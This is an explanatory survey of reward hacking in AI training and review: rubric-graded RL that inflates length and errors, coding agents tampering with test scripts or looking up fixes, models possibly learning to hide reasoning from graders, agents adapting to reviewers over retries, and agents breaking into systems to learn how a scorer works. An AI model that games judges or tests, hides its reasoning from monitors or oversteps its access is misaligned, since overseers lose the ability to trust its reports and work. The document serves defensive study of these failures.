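The panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. After training, the answers were 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

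The judge had mostly applied the rubrics correctly, but the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be true or to leave something out carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of criteria met in the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share in the second fell slightly.

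This imbalance is hard to avoid when writing a rubric, because a doctor can list the facts that an answer about an elbow injury should include but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. Even in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, 76% of the weight is on what an answer should contain. So the trained model's higher HealthBench scores don't settle whether its answers were better.

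The comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral either, because the judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. No doctor compared the answers. A reader might reasonably accept a longer answer for the sake of completeness, but the loss of accuracy is harder to excuse, particularly in medical advice.

Overall quality fell less with a better judge. In medicine, it fell 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell 1.65 and 0.31. But even a perfect judge would have rewarded the numbered list of causes, because the rubric gives credit for one. Each setting had only one training run, and the evidence linking the rubrics' imbalance to the worse answers is correlational. Retraining with rebalanced rubrics would test whether the imbalance caused them.

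### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers to either HealthBench's hardest questions or research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark.

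With ordinary training, both judges' scores for the largest model rose at first. In medicine, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score ended almost 22 points below its peak. Late in training, the science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

Rubric dropout omits a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward and draws a new selection at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable.

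Averaged over many steps, each criterion keeps the same relative influence, but a narrow trick is rewarded less reliably. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points spread over ten criteria. When half the criteria are missing, the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. Training should therefore favour broad improvement over tricks that satisfy one criterion, although Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

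The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout, which leaves out some of the criteria, slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, with half the criteria left out, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. In medicine, leaving out 60% did slightly worse than leaving out none, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

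A rubric may also repeat a criterion in different words. Three of the criteria for nursemaid's elbow state that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

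Most of these figures come from single runs, and the few repeated runs varied a lot. For the middle-sized model in medicine, one run with half the criteria left out scored 26.2%, three points more than ordinary training. A second run scored 23.1%, within a tenth of a point of ordinary training. Whether grouping helped there also depends on which runs one compares. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, and dropout usually helped at all three sizes, which counts in its favour.

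### Knowing when to stop

Stopping ordinary science training at its peak would have produced a model that scored 67.5%, ten points higher than the late score with dropout. Stopping at the right time matters more than using dropout, but only a held-out judge showed when to stop.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record can't replace such a judge. The record contains the prompts, the answers, the judge's verdicts and anything one can calculate from the model's weights. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, the verdict and the resulting weight update are the same as if the answer were right. A run full of wrongly accepted answers could leave the same record as a run with none, so no analysis of the record alone is guaranteed to tell them apart, however much of it the developer keeps.

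The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing else about which answers are correct. An audit, in which someone checks a sample of the accepted answers, provides that knowledge. In experiments that included a language model, Moya and colleagues used audits to correct the training. This reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had the model write answers, and calculated

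gap = average log-probability of each word without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

Tokens are the words or parts of words that models work with. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that.

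This doesn't contradict the proof, because the method adds the assumption that the model writes good answers when it can see the rubric. It did so according to the panel's rubric scores. But if the rubric leaves out accuracy or brevity, the model's answers could steadily get closer to what the rubric describes while getting worse.

### Experiments with a known right answer

In all these studies, the held-out judge is another model that might be wrong. Two other experiments avoid some of this uncertainty by deliberately building a flaw into the judge.

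In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset they tested, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It usually started sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

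*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true score. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool it tries to use and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determine each decision. A model has to explain a decision by naming those features. Its true score is an F1 score for the features it names, with penalties for a wrong decision or an answer that is too long.

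The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score as its reward, then repeated the training with various flawed judges. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Two figures in the table are from two runs.

| What the judge rewards | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Naming enough features to justify the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
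| Naming all the needed features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.714 |
| The exact score, but misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The score under an out-of-date set of rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| The score, with Claude Haiku deciding which features the answer names | 0.865 |

One judge checked only whether an explanation named enough features and did not penalize unnecessary ones, so the model learned to name almost all of them. One explanation named eight features when three determined the decision. In the first run, this judge's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

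The judge that looked only at the decision failed in a different way. The model soon got every decision right, so all its answers to a prompt received the same reward, and in 137 of the 150 steps the training algorithm had nothing to reinforce.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested each judge on explanations whose true scores they knew. They measured how often the judge preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. Both kinds of error affected how much damage the judge did. At the same rate of ranking errors, judges that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as judges that scored too low. A lenient judge rewards some bad behaviour that the model can learn, while a strict judge mostly fails to reward good work. The out-of-date rules gave the wrong scores but ranked explanations nearly correctly, and they did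 little harm.

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. In all ten repeat settings, the model trained with the judge that required only enough features ended with a lower true score than the model trained on the exact score, clearly so in seven. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't find out why it was smaller. Lenient judges again led to lower true scores than strict ones, but the estimate of the difference was very imprecise.

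The rubric experiments fit this pattern. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly denied credit on 4.4%, and its errors in Yang and colleagues' study were almost all lenient. The finding also supports OpenAI's decision to train on a judge that catches more mistakes, even though it also raises more false alarms. But a judge can be too strict, because a model learns as little when every answer is rejected as when every answer is accepted.

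Training on a model's verdicts does not always lead to gaming, since Claude Haiku did no measurable harm in its one run as a judge. But its task was unusually easy, because it only had to identify which of ten features an explanation mentioned.

### Penalizing shortcuts in coding

Before the Qwen Team added its trajectory monitor, it had removed later fixes from the version history of its training tasks and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* reports that a Qwen model still tampered with the test scripts in 8% of attempts and retrieved an existing solution in 4%. Only 41% of the tampering attempts passed, compared with 72% of the retrieval attempts and 60% of all attempts. Looking up the answer was therefore the shortcut that training was most likely to reinforce.

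The team's monitor compares each trajectory with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the web page that contains the original fix. A match reduces the reward. After each period of training, a model reviews a sample of trajectories, particularly those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. The team then adds new shortcuts that keep appearing to the list.

The team trained one model with the monitor and one without it, then tested both on three versions of SWE-bench. These are the averages; the third row is the sum of the first two.

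| Share of tasks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no flag | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with a flag | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, which passed almost eight points more tasks.

The monitor that set the penalty also decided which passes counted as clean. If the model learned a shortcut that was not on the list, every success from it would appear in the top row. The figures show that the model stopped doing what the monitor flags, but not that it stopped cheating. Updating the list regularly reduces this problem, though the reviewing model can also miss shortcuts.

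The 20-point gain in clean passes may also overstate how much the model's programming improved. When the unmonitored model looked up a fix, the task counted as a failure, even if the model could have solved it on its own. Testing both models without access to the internet or the version history would give a fairer comparison.

The team's other judge removes badly specified training tasks and never scores solutions. Training on the tasks it kept improved results on two of the three benchmarks but made little difference on the third, SWE-bench Verified.

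### A judge that uses the web page

To evaluate web pages, the Qwen Team first used judges that read the code and looked at screenshots. With a detailed checklist, these judges ranked eight models in much the same order as people did. But they matched human verdicts on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, and reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual answers. When the team used such judges to supply the reward, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score more than it improved the pages.

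The team then built a judge that operates the page:

1. A model reads the task and a description of the page, and plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen.
3. A model scores the recording and the code against the checklist.

With this judge, the length of the code stayed stable and the model's test scores were higher. Padding no longer raised the reward, because hundreds of extra lines that style an unused menu look impressive in the source but change nothing in the recording. The protection is incomplete because the judge still reads the code, and because the fixed list of actions leaves some of the page untested.

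Better evidence comes from a test with human graders. The team had a model write four versions of each page, kept the ones this judge preferred, and trained the model on them. Its score from the human graders rose from 78 to 84.

Judging an entire software project proved harder. The team's judge often read the code without running it, and sometimes fixed the author's bugs before grading or excused failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of several programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but still more detailed instructions lowered that to 59.6%. Training on the projects it approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random sample of the same size. Training on all the projects, about twice as many, required no judge and gave 24.8.

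The team also used people's reactions as a training signal. It collected senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant at the company, and a model labelled each reply as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening requests, 20% of replies were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. Training that made rejected behaviour less likely and approved behaviour more likely raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations. Because the engineers had already written their replies, the model being trained could not learn to flatter them, though it could still learn from the labelling model's mistakes.

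### The grader that read the reasoning

All of these developers chose what their judges would see. OpenAI accidentally let some graders see GPT-5.4 Thinking's written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI found that penalizing a model for reasoning that a monitor has flagged can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping.

OpenAI discovered the accident after building a system that automatically detects this kind of training and running it on past training runs. It published the results in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft at OpenAI's invitation, describes the main evidence:

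- Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other.
- OpenAI's tests of how well a monitor can use the models' reasoning found no large decline.
- OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately exposed reasoning to graders. Various amounts of this training failed to change the features of the reasoning that OpenAI measured, and all but one experiment affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

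Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to leave out signs of power-seeking or other worrying aims at about 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably show an attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be early evidence that a model had bad aims.

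The remaining doubt comes from the scale of the training. The comparison between graders was too coarse to rule out that seeing the reasoning had changed 1% of their scores. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, and the accident affected 1.5% of them, the changed scores could have covered up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's experiments also measured features such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and a habit of occasionally mentioning a bad aim might disappear after much less training.

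OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. The reviewer still thought the post would not convince a reader who assumed the worst about the company, because some claims rest on evidence OpenAI did not share.

OpenAI's new detection system may prevent a repeat of its accident. Anthropic's similar accident was larger, and Redwood Research reports it exposed the model's reasoning to graders in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. But keeping the reasoning away from graders may not be enough to protect it. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on any habit of concealment. Training on final answers alone can also change how a model reasons. Redwood's reviewer thinks either effect could easily matter more than the accident.

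## How repeated feedback lets the author adapt to the reviewer

An agent can learn what a reviewer accepts without any change to its weights. It submits the database program, revises it in response to the reviewer's comments, and resubmits it until the reviewer approves. The comments stay in the agent's context, so by the fourth submission it has a good deal of information about this reviewer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls this adaptation to a fixed evaluator. It differs from best-of-n selection, where nothing carries over from one draft to the next.

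Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case from a system that reviews contracts and company policies. A judge compared an agent's explanations with a human reviewer's, and a model repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the new instructions made the agent wrap every explanation in standard text full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. This is one incident in a private system that outsiders cannot rerun, though it is a very clear example.

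### Five attempts at the same review

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad program 10% of the time, and an agent keeps submitting bad programs. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With ten attempts it is 65%.

A late approval is also weaker evidence that a program is good than an early one. Suppose half of the agent's programs are good, the reviewer approves good ones 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, and the agent resubmits each rejected program without improving it. A program that passes on the first attempt is 90% likely to be good, but this falls to 50% on the second attempt and 10% on the third. A company that records the approval but not the number of attempts can't tell early approvals from late ones.

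Writing a new solution each time doesn't solve the problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts can't reduce the chance that an accepted solution is wrong. When they counted the harm from wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because a reviewer tends to repeat its verdict on the same fault. Comments can raise or lower the chance of a false accept, as these made-up figures illustrate.

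| Chance of a false accept on each attempt | After five attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% every time, independently | 41% |
| Always the same verdict on the same program | 10% |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, as the agent learns what the reviewer checks | 68% |
| 10%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 2%, as the reviewer follows up its earlier findings | 27% |

All four rows apply only if the program stays bad. Comments can also help the agent fix it, and approving it is then no longer a mistake.

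The reviewer's error rate on a single attempt doesn't show which row applies, so a company has to measure the loop's final output. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does this with thirteen models, paired as coders and verifiers. The verifier can reject up to four candidates per problem, and the coder receives its reviews. The study compares how often the delivered programs game the tests with and without a verifier.

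Wahi's system allows three attempts at each change to an agent's instructions. The model that drafts the changes keeps earlier objections in its context, so Wahi warns that a change approved on the third attempt may be better or may just suit the reviewer better. He calls the limit "a mitigation, not a solution". In about fifty rounds, the reviewer approved six changes that the system later reversed because they lowered the agent's score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reversals show that approvals can be badly wrong, but they don't show that retries caused the errors. Longer search did not reliably produce better programs in SpecBench either.

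### An essay-editing loop from 2024

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran an early experiment on a loop of this kind, using 23 essays that people had written for college applications. A judge model scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. An author model then rewrote the essay, and the loop ran for five rounds. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both roles.

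Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody scored more than one version from the same run of the loop.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores rose for later versions of the essays.

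Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge received. When GPT-3.5 had the same history in both roles, the judge's scores diverged from human scores, and the gap grew with a longer shared history. When one role received one earlier round and the other received three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays, the study could have missed a remaining gap.

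They suggest that a model in both roles exploits its own misreadings of the rubric, but one of their controls casts doubt on this. A second judge, which used the same model and rubric but saw each essay without the history, gave scores close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a misreading built into the model, this judge should have overrated them too. It seems more likely that the conversation inflated the scores, since a judge that has asked for changes and then sees them made has a reason to raise its score. Khullar and colleagues' finding that a patch's place in the conversation affects its rating is consistent with this.

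If that is right, judging the final version in a new session would remove much of the inflation. It would not have helped in Wahi's case, where the agent's wording exploited a preference that the judge would probably have in any session. Wahi's system used models released in 2026, so the problem also persists in models newer than GPT-3.5.

### The statistics of a reused test set

Researchers have studied a similar problem in machine learning competitions, where people predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard scores every submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. A competitor submits random guesses at a list of yes-or-no labels, keeps the submissions that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote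 adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, 400 random submissions should be enough to score about 57%, though the combined answer would still score 50% on new data.

Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard gives away:

1. The organizer chooses a margin, such as 0.01, and keeps a record of the competitor's best published score.
2. For each new submission, the organizer calculates the score on the hidden labels.
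3. If the score beats the record by more than the margin, the organizer publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and it becomes the new record.
4. Otherwise, the organizer shows the old record again.

With a margin of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can improve only about a hundred times, however many submissions there are. For k submissions and n hidden examples, Blum and Hardt prove that a suitable margin keeps the published record close to the competitor's true best score. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

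(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), which is much faster.

Reusing a test set often does little harm in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the ranking hardly changed. They point out that competitors who check only whether a new attempt clearly beats their previous best already use the leaderboard much as the Ladder would. The protection is weaker if one competitor has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A hundred copies of an agent that share their feedback would create the same problem.

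Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, deal with a wider range of questions. In their setting, an analyst works on a training set and wants to know whether the results also hold on a hidden set, called the holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy.
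2. The algorithm calculates it on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold that includes some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training value. The analyst could already calculate that, so the only new information is that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout value with noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
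5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the analyst asks m questions, the budget is B, and every answer should be within τ of the truth with probability at least 1 − β. For some constant C, it is enough for the holdout to contain

n = C × (ln(m/β) / τ²) × √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))

examples. The number of questions matters only through its logarithm, so a million questions need less than twice as much data as a thousand when β is 5%. The budget matters much more, since four times the budget needs twice the data.

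### What carries over to a judge that writes comments

Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that answers only yes or no and limits the chance of error by counting the possible sequences of earlier answers. If there are N such sequences, they could have led the analyst to at most N different next questions. The chance of an error on the next question is therefore at most N times what it would be for a question fixed in advance.

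The same argument applies to the reviewer with a 10% error rate. Suppose it returns only a verdict, and its error rate is at most 10% for any bad program chosen in advance. An agent that reaches a fifth attempt must have received four rejections, so N is 1. The chance of a false accept over five attempts is then at most 5 × 10%, or 50%, even if the attempts aren't independent. If the reviewer adds one comment from a list of ten, the limit for the next attempt rises to 10 × 10%, or 100%, which is no limit. A paragraph of free text could take far more than ten forms. Comments may raise the chance of a false accept much less than this, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

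A more basic problem is that these methods for reusing test data assume that the hidden examples are random draws from the population that matters. The test's errors are then sampling errors, which shrink as the hidden set grows. A judge's errors are often systematic and don't shrink this way. If a judge gives high scores to poor explanations that contain the right keywords, running it a thousand times measures its average score more precisely but doesn't give a better measure of whether the work meets the intent. An agent that already knows about this weakness can exploit it without any feedback.

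The mechanisms are also hard to copy. The Ladder needs a score that stays the same when an author submits the same work twice, but a judge's score can vary between sessions and with the history it is given. Thresholdout needs a training set comparable to the hidden one, and numbers to which it can add noise. Adding noise to a comment by changing words at random would make it useless for repairing the work. A company can still borrow the idea of a budget by counting the informative answers a reviewer has given an author and switching to a different reviewer when the budget runs out.

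### A second round of review

A company might add a second round to make the review harder to pass. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this on the 30 pieces of work with planted errors from his earlier study. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece and wrote questions about it, and a separate session of the same model answered them. A new session then reviewed the unchanged piece, given the questions and answers. The two rounds together raised 62% more false alarms than a single review (8.5 per piece, compared with 5.2). Recall rose from 53% to 61%, but precision fell from 30% to 20%.

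This evidence is weak because one researcher tested one model on 30 pieces, and the scoring again counts real errors that were not planted as false alarms. In his later study of mixed reviewers, Song writes that he does not rely on the conclusions of his earlier reports. He also summarizes this report as finding no improvement in recall, which contradicts the report's own figures.

Song explains the extra false alarms as faults that second-round reviewers invent because they feel pressure to find something new. But false alarms were most common when the second reviewer saw only the work and nothing from the first round. A simpler explanation is that a second review adds its own false alarms but mostly finds the same real errors as the first. The second round with questions and answers raised 3.2 more false alarms per piece and caught only 0.4 more planted errors.

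The result still points to a risk in loops that end only when the reviewer has no more comments: an agent that must act on every comment will spend some of its revisions changing correct work to suit the reviewer. Letting the author close a finding with a stated reason, as Anthropic does, avoids some of this, but the author could also use a persuasive reason to dismiss a real fault.

### How much a comment should reveal

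Withholding comments would stop much of this adaptation, but it would also make honest repairs much harder. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested different messages to agents that had made an invalid plan in TextWorld, a text-based game environment. A message that gave the error's location, the value found there and the permitted alternatives led to much better repairs than a raw error message.

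For the database program whose features work only singly, a reviewer could give several levels of detail:

| Comment | Use for repair | Use for getting past the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "Rejected" | Almost none | Almost none |
| "Some combinations of features fail" | Narrows the search | Shows what kind of test the reviewer runs |
| "This query fails because the grouping code can't find the joined column" | Points to the missing shared record | Allows a special case for this query |

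Programming contests use something close to the first level. In one condition in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the program's author gets a single line with the verdict, the number of the failed test and a score out of 100. This is more informative than a bare verdict, because an agent could change one part of its program at a time and see whether the score changes.

The third comment need not be dangerous if the reviewer checks the repair with a different query, which would distinguish a real repair from a special case written for the first query. It also helps if the comment cites a requirement in the specification, which the agent has already seen. Citing a requirement is harder when the intent is unwritten, because the comment may be the first statement of the criterion.

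Secret criteria can also block honest work. In Wahi's system, the written rules allowed up to three new examples per change, but an automated check rejected any change with more than one. The model that wrote the changes had not been given the lower limit, and the check rejected two changes for exceeding it.

### Limits on what the author can learn

Developers have several ways to make a reviewer harder to adapt to.

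| Measure | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | The number of chances for a false accept | May stop an honest author just before the last repair |
| Bare verdicts | The information in each answer | Leaves the author to guess what is wrong |
| Fresh reviewer | The influence of earlier rounds | May share the old reviewer's blind spots |
| Rotating held-out tests | The value of fitting the work to old tests | Somebody has to keep writing good new tests |
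| Random audits | How long bad approvals go unnoticed | Catches a bad program only if it is in the sample |

A limit on attempts is the easiest to enforce. OpenAI's Codex Auto-review, for example, includes a stop after repeated denials. In the simplest case above, allowing two attempts instead of five reduces the chance of a false accept from 41% to 19%. But the limit counts only official submissions. *Review Arcade* (2026) studies how authors can tune scientific papers to model reviewers, and it lets the author get private reviews before submitting. In its experiments, this private reviewer uses the same model and prompt as the official one, so an author in that position could test as many revisions as it likes without using up an official attempt.

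A review process that uses fresh reviewers needs a rule for handling earlier rejections. If any single approval is enough, each new reviewer adds another chance of a mistaken approval, and the agent can keep asking until one approves. A company can avoid this by turning each confirmed fault into a test that later versions must pass. New reviewers then don't need to read the earlier argument.

Held-out tests stay useful longer if the author gets only an overall score. Wahi's system returns the pass rate on held-out cases without showing which ones failed. In its largest test suite, a round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, a sign that the improvement was real. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, too few to show more than a gross failure.

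Random audits also provide evidence of how often approved programs are bad, which approvals alone can't. If a fifth of approved programs are bad, a careful check of 20 random ones will almost certainly find at least one. If only one in fifty is bad, the chance falls to 33%, so a clean audit of that size doesn't rule out a low rate of bad approvals. The audit stays useful only if the author doesn't see the detailed findings, since they would otherwise become another set of comments to adapt to.

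All of these measures can fail if the author learns about the reviewer in some other way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A company therefore has to prevent the author from accessing the reviewer's prompt, rubric and code, as well as the expected answers.

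Wahi accidentally found a simple way to detect stolen answers. One of the 47 cases in a contract test suite wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent would do if it analysed the contract honestly. Agents that had found a stored copy of the answers passed all 47 cases, while the same agent setup without access to the files scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These cases wouldn't expose an agent that had read only the rubric, because it would still fail them.

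## Ordering the layers, setting thresholds and paying for them

Fresh reviewers, new held-out tests and audits all require money or people's time, and people's time is scarcer. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, in which developers using AI produced 30% more code with no significant increase in finished software. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.0 days to 10.5. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so when AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 2.5%.

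### A pipeline with made-up numbers

A company can save people's time by sending every change through an automated gate first and having a model review whatever passes. People then look at the changes the model flags, at risky changes, and at a random sample of the rest.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 50 of them gamed. The gate passes 90% of the honest changes and 80% of the gamed ones. The model reviewer then flags 90% of the gamed changes that reach it (its recall) and 2% of the honest ones (its false-alarm rate).

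| | Honest | Gamed | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Passed the gate | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 17 | 36 | 68% |
| Not flagged | 838 | 4 | 0.5% |

The gate barely changes the share of gamed work, because gamed changes are usually built to pass it. The reviewer does most to separate gamed changes from honest ones, but four gamed changes still get through.

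Honest changes outnumber gamed ones by about 21 to 1 at the review stage, so even a small increase in the false-alarm rate greatly reduces the share of flags that are right. At 10%, the reviewer would flag about 86 honest changes, and only 30% of its flags would be right. The share also falls when gaming is rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 changes were gamed, 17% of flags would be right even at the original 2% false-alarm rate. So if a company's agents start to cheat less, its reviewer's flags will become less reliable even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

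### Why cheap checks go first

Suppose a run of the gate costs 5 cents and a person spends half an hour on each change, at $100 an hour. For the model reviewer, the table uses $1.19, the average Cloudflare reports for its own system.

| Layer | Changes | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1,000 | $0.05 | $50 |
| Model reviewer | 895 | $1.19 | $1,065 |
| People, on flagged changes | 53 | $50 | $2,650 |
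| People, on a random 5% of the rest | 42 | $50 | $2,100 |

The total is $5,865, before any extra reading of risky changes. Having people read all 895 changes that passed the gate would cost $44,750.

A simple rule gives the cheapest order for two checks, A and B, if a failed check ends the process and the results are independent. Let c be the cost of a check and r the share of changes it stops. Running A first costs

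c_A + (1 − r_A) × c_B

per change, and this is cheaper than running B first if

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

The check with the lowest cost per change stopped should go first, which here is the gate. Out of 1,000 changes, it stops 105, at about 48 cents per change stopped. The reviewer would stop about 64 of the same 1,000, at nearly $19 per change stopped.

Putting the gate first spares the model reviewer 105 changes, which saves only about $125 at this price. But prices vary widely. GitLab's *Unblock agentic software delivery with governed code review* (2026) advertises a flat $0.25 per review, while Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average of $15 to $25 for a slower review by a team of agents. At $20 per review, the gate would save $2,100.

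### What an early filter hides

The ten gamed changes that the gate stopped are good evidence that the agents cheat, but the reviewer in this pipeline never sees them. CAISI found that attempts at cheating were much more common than successes. If each rejected change goes straight back to the agent that wrote it, the agent can keep trying until a cheat works, and the company will learn only about the attempts that got through the gate.

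The gate also stopped 95 honest changes. Most of them probably contain real errors, but some may have failed because of a faulty test, which the author cannot fix. Sending a random tenth of all rejected changes to the model reviewer would cost about $12 and give the company some evidence about both problems.

Filters that determine how closely a change is reviewed can also hide important changes from reviewers. Cloudflare removes automatically generated files before review, but it keeps database migrations, because tools often mark these as generated even though they change how a database stores its data. It also assigns fewer reviewers to small changes. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. A filter based only on size would have given that change the lightest review. Regardless of a change's size, Cloudflare always gives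 a full review to files whose location suggests that they affect security.

### Choosing checks for the gate

In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) tried to build a gate from one team's review habits. Claude models read 4,176 review comments and summaries from twelve reviewers and proposed 57 checks, 12 of which needed judgement. Claude then looked for violations in about 500 recent changes. Human and AI reviewers had together raised 75% of the problems that needed judgement, but only 14% of the missing tests and 10% of the problems that a script could find. Scripts would therefore be most useful for finding the kinds of problems that reviewers most often miss.

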